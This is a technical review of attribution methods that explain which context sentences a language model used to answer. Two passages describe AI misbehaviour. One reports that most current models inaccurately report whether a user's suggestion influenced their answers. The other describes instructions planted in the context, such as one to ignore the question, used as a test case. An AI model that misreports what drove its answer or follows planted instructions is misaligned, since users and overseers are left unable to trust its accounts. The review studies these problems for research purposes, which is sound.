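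A second mismatch is between masking a word and replacing it. A model's "yes" might depend on each film having *some* description, but not on which one. Masking "documentary" would then change the output, but replacing it with "romance" would not. DiffMask would be right to keep the word, but people would be wrong to infer that the answer depends on the word's meaning. Ye and colleagues' example doesn't show whether this happened, but masking the two words and rerunning the model would.

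I therefore don't think the table shows that DiffMask is unfaithful. It does show that DiffMask's scores should not be used to predict how a model will respond to new facts, at least with simple rules like these. The results were poor in all three settings.

The same caution applies to the other methods, because every accuracy in the table depends on both an explanation method and a hand-made rule. The researchers proposed the winning method and wrote both the rules and the HotpotQA alterations. They looked through 61 yes-no questions to get 50, skipping some whose passages had no explicit words to change, so the results may not extend to questions about more abstract properties. They also concede that some altered passages are unlikely, such as one describing a romance film about smoking.

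### Comparing explanations with expected reasoning

Another way to choose the words is to decide beforehand which ones a competent reader would need. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) do this for comparison and for coreference (working out whom a word like "he" refers to). For example, to answer the comparison question "Which film came out earlier, Blind Shaft or The Mask Of Fu Manchu?", a reader has to interpret the question, find the two dates in the passage, and pick the earlier one.

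They tested the last step in two ways. First, they changed "earlier" to "later" and checked whether the model switched to the other film. Then they checked whether "earlier" scored significantly higher than the less relevant words of the question. An explanation "aligns" if the model answers both versions correctly and the expected words score higher. The table shows the results for comparison questions.

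| Model | F1, original | F1, altered | Alignment, integrated gradients (%) | Alignment, occlusion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 33.8 | 67.0 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 82.2 | 42.0 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 86.3 | 16.3 |

(BERT-small cannot have answered 86.3% of the questions correctly in both versions with an F1 of 45.3 on one of them. The alignment percentages presumably cover only the questions that a model got right both times.)

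The two methods give different results for which models use the right words. Occlusion, which here replaces one word at a time with a mask token, mostly gives higher alignment for the larger models, and integrated gradients gives the reverse. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may fail to capture how the models work, or that it may be faithful and heavy reliance on the comparative may be a bad sign. In favour of the second explanation, BERT-small's answers exactly matched the correct ones for 87% of the original questions containing the common words "earlier", "first" or "older", but for only 28% of the others.

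For the larger models, the altered questions are evidence against integrated gradients. When a model switches correctly from one film to the other after a change to the comparative alone, the comparative must have affected its answer, so a faithful explanation should give it some weight. But alignment requires the comparative to get more weight than the rest of the question, which a faithful explanation need not do. A low alignment score therefore suggests that the method is unfaithful but doesn't prove it.

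Success on one alteration is also weak evidence of success on another. The training data contained both "younger" and "older". When the researchers used replacements absent from that data, such as "more mature" for "younger", RoBERTa-large's F1 on the altered questions fell from 98.9 to 77.2. A heat map that correctly highlights "younger" doesn't show which replacements the model can handle.

Coreference was harder for every model. When the researchers added a sentence that changed whom a pronoun referred to, RoBERTa-large's F1 fell from 92.0 to 70.7. They concluded that the models do not follow the expected steps for coreference. However, a simple heuristic that picks a likely sentence and then a name of the right type reached an F1 of only 21.5, so the models must be doing something better than that, and neither kind of explanation showed what it was.

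### Later simulation tests

More recent studies replace the hand-made rule with a trained classifier or a language model. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used passages that contradict a model's memory, much as Abbas and colleagues did. One passage places a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. Sun and colleagues measured how well the five highest scores in the passage predict whether the model answered from the passage or from memory.

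In Sun and colleagues' study, replacing one token at a time with padding removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the model's behaviour in half the combinations of model and dataset, with a lot of variation. Integrated gradients and attention weights removed only about 9%, even though both had scored well on removal-based tests of faithfulness. This is further evidence that a good score on those tests does not make an explanation useful for prediction. However, Sun and colleagues predicted behaviour on the same input, which is easier than predicting the response to an altered one.

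*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses a design closer to Ye and colleagues', with 1,204 pairs of SQuAD 2.0 questions, each pair about the same passage. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, is given another language model's answer to the first question and predicts that model's answer to the second, once without an explanation and once with one. The attributions come from perturbing the input, and a template turns them into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

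Showing the judge the highest-scoring sentence raised its exact matches by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Showing it the highest-scoring token changed them by −1.1 to 0.6 points. Showing it both the sentence and its top tokens helped less than showing the sentence alone. Word-level heat maps may be too fine-grained to help a reader predict the model's next answer.

The model's own step-by-step reasoning raised the judge's accuracy most, by 18.4 to 24.0 points, but much of this gain probably came from helping the judge understand the passage. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and by 18.2 on average when the judge predicted other models' answers. In one example, the reasoning includes the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asks when that office was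 founded. This observation would help any competent judge, whichever model wrote it. The gains from highlighted sentences need the same check, since highlighting a relevant sentence can also help a judge who learns nothing about the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, have a stronger control. They compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, and the models' own explanations gave better predictions. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from tables of data, such as patient records, rather than on passages. To measure the benefit they divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

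$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

The result was between 11% and 37%. But 5 to 15% of the explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong answer.

The choice of predictor can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) is a study of models' explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes. In that study, training a model to explain itself produced explanations that helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Ye and colleagues used a threshold as their predictor, which is about as weak as a predictor can be, so their ranking of methods may not hold when the predictor is a person or a capable language model.

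### When the order of paragraphs changes the answer

In another test, Ye and colleagues changed only the order of the paragraphs, and this often changed the model's answer. They suspect that the model had learned where answers tend to appear, for instance in the first paragraph. They say that current attribution methods cannot indicate such effects. A heat map cannot show them because it scores words, and reordering the paragraphs keeps every word.

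The problem persists in language models that answer from retrieved documents. *Stable-RAG* (2026) reports that answers vary substantially with the order of five documents, even when the document containing the answer always comes first. Explanations can also have their own position bias. When Sun and colleagues gave models two long passages with competing answers, token ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier one, regardless of which passage the model had used. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias.

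An explanation can describe the effects of document order if its format allows it to. *RAGE Against the Machine* (2024) searches for the reordering closest to the original that changes the model's answer. It produces statements like "the answer changes if these two documents are swapped", which readers can check by running the model once more. Trying every order is feasible for five documents (120 orders) but not for ten (about 3.6 million).

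Position may matter less on average than these examples suggest. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) found in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* that arranging documents to suit a model's preferences worked no better than shuffling them, because good search systems also rank misleading passages highly, and those passages also have less influence in a poor position. But gains on some questions can cancel losses on others, so the order could still have decided the particular answer someone wants to explain, even if the average is stable.

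## Does erasure work for models that write their answers?

Erasure's main difficulty with span-selecting models is that they can answer only with words from the passage, so deleting the answer makes it impossible to give. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so it can still produce "Stanford University" after an experimenter deletes every mention of the university. But language models raise two other difficulties. They can word the same answer in many ways, and they may have learned the answer in training and not need the passage.

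*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the task of explaining the answers a model writes context attribution. It splits the context into sources, usually sentences, and scores each one by how much it contributed to the response. A citation, by contrast, identifies text that *supports* the response. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no source supports the statement, but context attribution should still point to the misread sentence.

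### Scoring a finished response

The basic method is again leave-one-out. Write $C$ for the context, $Q$ for the question and $R$ for the response. The score of source $s_i$ is

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)-\log p(R\mid C\setminus s_i,Q)$$

The experimenter gives the model the shortened context and the original response, without having it write a new one, and records the probability of each response token given the tokens before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole response.

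To explain one statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the likelihood of only that statement's tokens and leave the earlier part of the response in place. This can lower the scores for later statements. Suppose a response begins "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University" and later mentions "their week at Stanford". Deleting the evidence makes the first mention much less likely, but the second is still easy to predict from the first.

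### Fixed and fresh responses

The model could have worded its original response differently. In the invented example below, the model wrote "The Broncos practiced at Stanford University". Sentence A of the context has similar phrasing, and sentence B helps the model tell the two teams' practice grounds apart.

| | Full context | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original wording | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
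| Leave-one-out score | – | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Probability of any response that names Stanford University | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Sentence A's score is more than three times sentence B's, but removing A hardly affects which place the model names, while removing B changes the place about half the time. An experimenter who has the model write a new answer after each removal would see this difference, and would also learn which place replaces Stanford.

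*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* gives three examples of new responses generated after the researchers removed the text that their attribution method had highlighted. One question asks which two regions grow most of China's rice. The part of the original response that the paper quotes copied the opening of a Wikipedia page and named no regions. The new response described rice growing along the Yangtze and in the south and southwest, which is closer to an answer. The paper notes only that the name of a county has disappeared. A fall in the original response's log-probability would correctly show that the removed text had influenced it, but would not show that the model answered better without that text.

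Sampling several new responses for each removal takes more computation than scoring a fixed response, and the experimenter also has to decide which responses give the same answer. With four samples, the standard error of the share that name Stanford can be as high as 25 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 takes 100 samples per removal. For a context of 50 sentences, that means 5,000 new responses, compared with 51 runs when the response is fixed. A compromise that needs less computation is to score two fixed responses that differ only in the place, one with "Stanford University" and one with "San Jose State", and measure how each removal changes the difference between their scores, which largely cancels effects on the shared wording.

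### Answers from stored knowledge

A language model may also keep its answer after the evidence is deleted because it learned the fact in training. If deleting the sentence about Stanford lowers the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, the sentence gets a score of 0.05. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that context attribution should credit no source when a statement comes from stored knowledge, so a score near zero is appropriate if the model answered from memory. But the sentence would get the same score if the model copied the answer from the passage and used its memory only when the sentence was deleted.

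Replacing the fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did, helps to show whether a model takes its answer from the passage or from what it learned in training. However, a model might use the passage only when it matches what the model learned.

*On Mechanistic Circuits* compares what happens inside a model when it answers from a passage and when it answers from memory. It uses 1,000 factual questions, each with two versions of a passage about its subject. One version replaces the right answer with a plausible but false one, such as "Located in Africa" for a mountain in Antarctica. A model that gives the false answer must have taken it from the passage. The other version replaces the right answer with a dash, so a model that still answers "Antarctica" is supposedly answering from memory.

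The researchers then looked for the parts of the network that produce each kind of answer. They ran the model on a corrupted question and passage, copied the activity of one component into the normal run, held the other components at their normal values, and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For answers from the passage, replacing the activity of about ten attention heads (units that each compute one set of attention weights) pushed the average probability below 0.05. Answers from memory took more than 30 heads to disrupt and depended more on the layers between the attention layers. Increasing the attention on the answer's place in the passage switched 92% of the answers from memory to the passage.

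They report little overlap between the two sets of components. But for Llama-3-8B, six of the 14 attention heads they list for reading from the passage are also on the longer list for memory, including the head that ranks first there. The passages with a dash also contain other clues. The one about the mountain mentions the Ellsworth Mountains and an icy landscape, so a model that answers "Antarctica" may be combining the passage with what it has stored. So it is doubtful that every answer comes from only the passage or only memory.

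One of the heads that read from the passage attends mostly to the answer. The researchers used this head to build an attribution method that highlights the text it attends to most while the model writes, with no additional runs. In tests on 1,000 news summaries and 1,000 long answers to questions, deleting the highlighted text changed the log-probability of the original response more than deleting the text chosen by the comparison methods.

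However, the same head still attends strongly to the dash when the model answers from memory, so the method would wrongly attribute the answer to the passage. Erasure could catch this mistake, because removing the sentence with the dash would probably leave the answer about as likely as before. The two kinds of evidence are therefore more useful together than alone, because attention shows where the model looked up the answer, or would have, and erasure tests whether the answer depended on that text.

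### Fitting a model to random removals

Leave-one-out needs a run for every sentence, which is expensive for a long context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs with ContextCite. It keeps or deletes each source at random with equal probability, and records the probability $p$ of the original response. After repeating this, typically 32 times or more, it fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

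where $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the source's score. The left side is the logit of the probability, which can take any value, whereas a linear formula for $p$ itself could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak weights to exactly zero, so the method can handle a context with more sentences than it has runs. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica came with 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough to identify the two that mattered. On the logit scale, the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects. The method relies on the assumption that only a few sentences matter and that their effects add up. In the earlier example of two sentences that each suffice for the answer, the effects don't add up on the logit scale either.

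Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two measures. The first is how far the response's log-probability falls after removing the top one, three or five sources. The second is whether, across random removals, the response tends to be more probable when the remaining sources have a higher total score. They used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from HotpotQA, TyDi QA (questions on whole Wikipedia articles) and a set of news articles to summarise. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients and the similarity between source and response. Average attention came close for Llama but did badly for Phi.

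These results favour ContextCite for a familiar reason, since the second measure tests what the method is fitted to predict. A test with planted instructions is more independent. The researchers hid instructions in the context, such as one to ignore the question, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. There is little doubt that this text caused the response, because the model would be unlikely to write it otherwise. But this is also an easy case, because the instruction appears only once and the model can't have produced the response from stored knowledge.

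Llama-3-8B also wrote new answers from only the top-scoring sentences. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the average F1 was higher than with the full context. Selecting these sentences is therefore useful for getting better answers, but they don't fully explain the original ones. If they did, the model should have repeated those answers, including the mistakes. The higher F1 means that some answers changed, so the discarded sentences must have influenced the original answers, perhaps by distracting the model.

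### Making leave-one-out faster

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, keep leave-one-out as the goal and look for cheaper ways to approximate it. They combine several shortcuts.

The first way to speed up the test is to store intermediate results. In this kind of language model, the computation for a token depends only on the tokens before it. If an experimenter removes sentence 30, the results for sentences 1 to 29 stay the same, and the model can reuse them. This saves about half the computation in theory. In practice, it made the test about 1.6 times as fast and changed the scores only by rounding errors.

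Grouping saves more computation but can change the result. AttriBoT first scores each paragraph by removing it, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then removes single sentences from the shortened context. Liu and colleagues justify this with a test of Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, where a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

That correlation doesn't show that the two are equal, or that grouping is safe for every question. A HotpotQA question comes with about ten paragraphs, most of them irrelevant, so a high correlation may come largely from the contrast between relevant and irrelevant paragraphs. If two paragraphs state the same fact, both can get a score near zero, and AttriBoT may discard both before it scores any sentences. Even when it keeps the right paragraphs, the sentence scores describe only the shortened context.

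Using a smaller stand-in model saves the most computation. The large model writes the response, and the small one only estimates how likely that response is after each removal. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.88. AttriBoT can also use the small model to select promising sources and then score those with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of those that stood out for the large model.

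Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these shortcuts on three datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Source | Sources per example | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 1,000 | sentence | 50.1 | 1,592 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | sentence | 41.2 | 1,249 |
| QASPER | 998 | paragraph | 38.2 | 4,116 |

(QASPER has questions about research papers in language processing. For SQuAD 2.0, they used only questions with an answer, and gave the model up to ten paragraphs of the article.)

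The fastest combinations were more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out. This is plausible because replacing a model of 70 billion parameters with one of 1 billion saves a factor of 70, storing results saves a factor of up to 2, and grouping saves a factor of about 4 on HotpotQA. With these combinations, explaining a response could take a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to write it. For the same amount of computing, AttriBoT also generally matched exact leave-one-out more closely than ContextCite, attention weights or gradients did, although attention weights did unusually well with Qwen 2.5-72B.

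Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean closeness to leave-one-out scores, which are themselves an explanation of the model's behavior. For each example, a statistical test picks out the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores, and AttriBoT does well if it ranks them near the top. An approximation could be perfect by this standard and still miss a sentence that the model used, if leave-one-out misses it too. The comparison is also unfair to ContextCite as a test of faithfulness, because ContextCite measures the effects of sources when about half of the others are missing.

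The high correlations between the small stand-ins' scores and the large model's may reflect what the context contains more than how the large model processed it. A 1-billion-parameter model presumably doesn't process text like one 70 times its size, but any competent language model will assign "Stanford University" a lower probability once the sentence containing it is removed. The human annotations in HotpotQA, which mark the sentences a reader needs, also suggest this. AttriBoT's shortcuts preserved agreement with these annotations better than agreement with the large model's scores. At a speed-up of 300 times, agreement with the annotations fell by only 10%.

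Leave-one-out and methods that approximate it fail on duplicated text, so Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates first. But the repetition may have affected the response, and an explanation of the cleaned context describes a different input from the one the model answered. An analyst should at least check that the model still gives the same answer without the duplicates.

### Learning which attention to trust

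Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid running new removals for every response. Their method, AT2, learns from past removals how much each attention head reveals about a source's influence. Write $a_{\ell h}(s)$ for the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. The score is

$$\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

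where the numbers $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every context. Training adjusts them until the scores predict, as well as possible, how random removals change the probability of a response. AT2 removes text by blocking attention to it.

Training AT2 takes 64,000 runs of the model, with 32 removals for each of 2,000 examples. With the same number of runs, ContextCite could explain 2,000 responses, so AT2 is worth training for someone who has many more than that to explain. Once trained, AT2 produces each explanation in less than half the time of a single run, even if it has to recalculate the attention weights.

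Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on 400 examples from each of four datasets, with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each response. Averaging the attention of all heads gave poor results for Phi, so the learned weights matter. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task being tested.

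AT2's training and evaluation both treat the effect of removing text as the ground truth. AT2 can therefore predict removal effects with little compute, but it also misses whatever removal misses. For example, if removing one of two duplicate sentences has no effect, AT2 learns to give such sentences low scores, even if the model took its answer from one of them.

AT2 also worked on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers treated each sentence of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's reasoning as a source, along with each sentence of the context. This shows which steps the final answer depends on, but not which parts of the context those steps came from.

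### Following the answer through intermediate steps

Written reasoning makes the problem of the fixed response worse. In the earlier passage, sentence A places the Broncos on the visiting college team's campus, and sentence B places that team at Stanford University. The model first writes "The Broncos shared a campus with the visiting college team", and then answers "Stanford University". If an experimenter deletes A but leaves the model's first sentence in place, that sentence still supplies the missing fact. A therefore gets a score near zero for the answer, although the model could not have reasoned this way without A.

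*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* proposes CAGE, which traces influence through the sentences a model writes before its answer. For each new sentence, CAGE scores the influence of every earlier sentence in the prompt and response, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scaled scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

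In this example, the model's first sentence might owe 0.90 to A and 0.10 to B, and the answer might owe 0.50 to that first sentence, 0.50 to B and nothing directly to A. (These shares are invented.) A method that counts only direct influence gives B all the credit. CAGE gives A 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, and B 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.55. If $A$ is the table of all direct shares and $I$ the identity matrix, the total influences are

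$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards, from earlier sentences to later ones.

The researchers test this on arithmetic word problems to which they added the words "Unrelated sentence." as distractors. They assume that the answer depends equally on all the original sentences, and calculate the fraction of those sentences whose share is within 50% of an equal share. The table shows the average of this fraction, where 1 is best, for two ways of measuring direct influence.

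| Model | Removal, direct only | Removal, with CAGE | Integrated gradients, direct only | Integrated gradients, with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3, 4B | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.582 | 0.580 |

As the example suggests, CAGE helps erasure a great deal, but it makes much less difference to integrated gradients. Even with CAGE, erasure gives fewer than half of the sentences a roughly equal share. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a model may depend on some sentences more than others.

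The multiplication assumes influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. If the model's first sentence also mentioned the hotel, drawn from a third source, that source would get some credit for the answer even if the answer used only the part about the campus. The paper describes the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct interpretation of the model's computation.

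A bigger difficulty is that the model may answer from stored knowledge. Since the sentences' shares must add up to 1, the prompt gets full credit for the answer even then. Removing any one sentence might have a tiny effect, but scaling these effects to add up to 1 would make some sentences look decisive. An analyst would have to look at the scores before scaling to notice that nothing in the prompt mattered much.

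### Models that return only text

All these methods need access to the model's probabilities or internal workings, but many commercial models provide only the text of the response. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute on prompts and responses from such a model. The substitute is a small network that scores how well prompt sentences and response sentences fit together. They train it to score real pairs higher than mismatched ones, such as half of one prompt paired with half of the response to a different prompt.

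A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a given statement in the response. Its training rewards selections that fit the statement well when the remaining sentences fit it badly. These two aims resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but they are measured with the substitute's score instead of the real model's output. Once trained, the selector needs no further access to the real model.

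Rezaee and colleagues describe this as observational attribution, not causal modelling. The distinction matters because a sentence about Stanford fits an answer about Stanford whether or not the model used it. If the context contains the fact but the model answered from memory, the selector has no obvious way to detect that. An optional training step could help. It sends the real model a prompt with only the selected sentences and updates the substitute with the response. This is erasure with a fresh response, so it requires some of the model calls that the method was meant to avoid.

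### Training models to report what they used

Asking a model which of the supplied texts its answer depended on would be simpler than erasing them, if the model could report this accurately. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test such reports in *Did the Model Use That?* They ask a factual question along with information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. The model must end its response with a line naming whatever it relied on, or "none". The researchers then remove the information, have the model answer four more times, and check the report against the new answers.

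They count the information as influential if the model's original answer agrees with it but at most one of the four new answers does. They count it as non-influential if the original answer disagrees with it or at least three of the new answers agree with it. They leave out the cases in between. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges whether two answers match, and its judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

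A label based on four answers is rather noisy when the model is unsure. If the model would give the suggested answer half the time on its own, the rule has a 31% chance of labeling the information influential, a 31% chance of labeling it non-influential, and a 38% chance of leaving the case out. The labels are much more reliable when the model nearly always or almost never gives the answer on its own.

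Eleven current models were poor at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. Nine acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of influential suggestions and credited 65% of the others, so its statements barely indicated which suggestions had mattered. Zhou and colleagues summarise both kinds of error by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information. Guessing gives 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

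CREDIT trains a model on its own responses, with only the last line rewritten to match the measured influence. The training examples cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. On new questions with user suggestions, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and all four trained models ended between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained with the labels shuffled among the examples stayed at chance, so learning the format doesn't fully explain the improvement. When a model was trained to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning reached 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

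A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it also does well on this test. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion by themselves. The better evidence for CREDIT comes from the answers that agree with the suggestion. The rule is no better than chance on these, but the trained models could still separate suggestions that had changed the answer from suggestions that hadn't. Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 cases across several types of information, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence.

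Zhou and colleagues state that they measure dependence, not internal reliance. If a model copies "Stanford University" from a passage but would have given the same answer from memory, the correct line is "none". That line is right for a user who wants to know whether the passage changed the answer, but it may mislead one who wants to know whether the answer independently confirms the passage, because the model may not have used its memory.

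They also tried prompts with two or three sources that supported conflicting answers, which the training had not included, and report that the improvement partly carried over. Removing one source at a time works fairly well for such conflicts. If one document names Stanford and the other names San Jose State, removing the one the model followed will often change the answer. The method has more trouble when both documents name Stanford, because removing either leaves the other. The rule then labels both as non-influential, and CREDIT would train the model to write "none" even if it needed one of them to answer.
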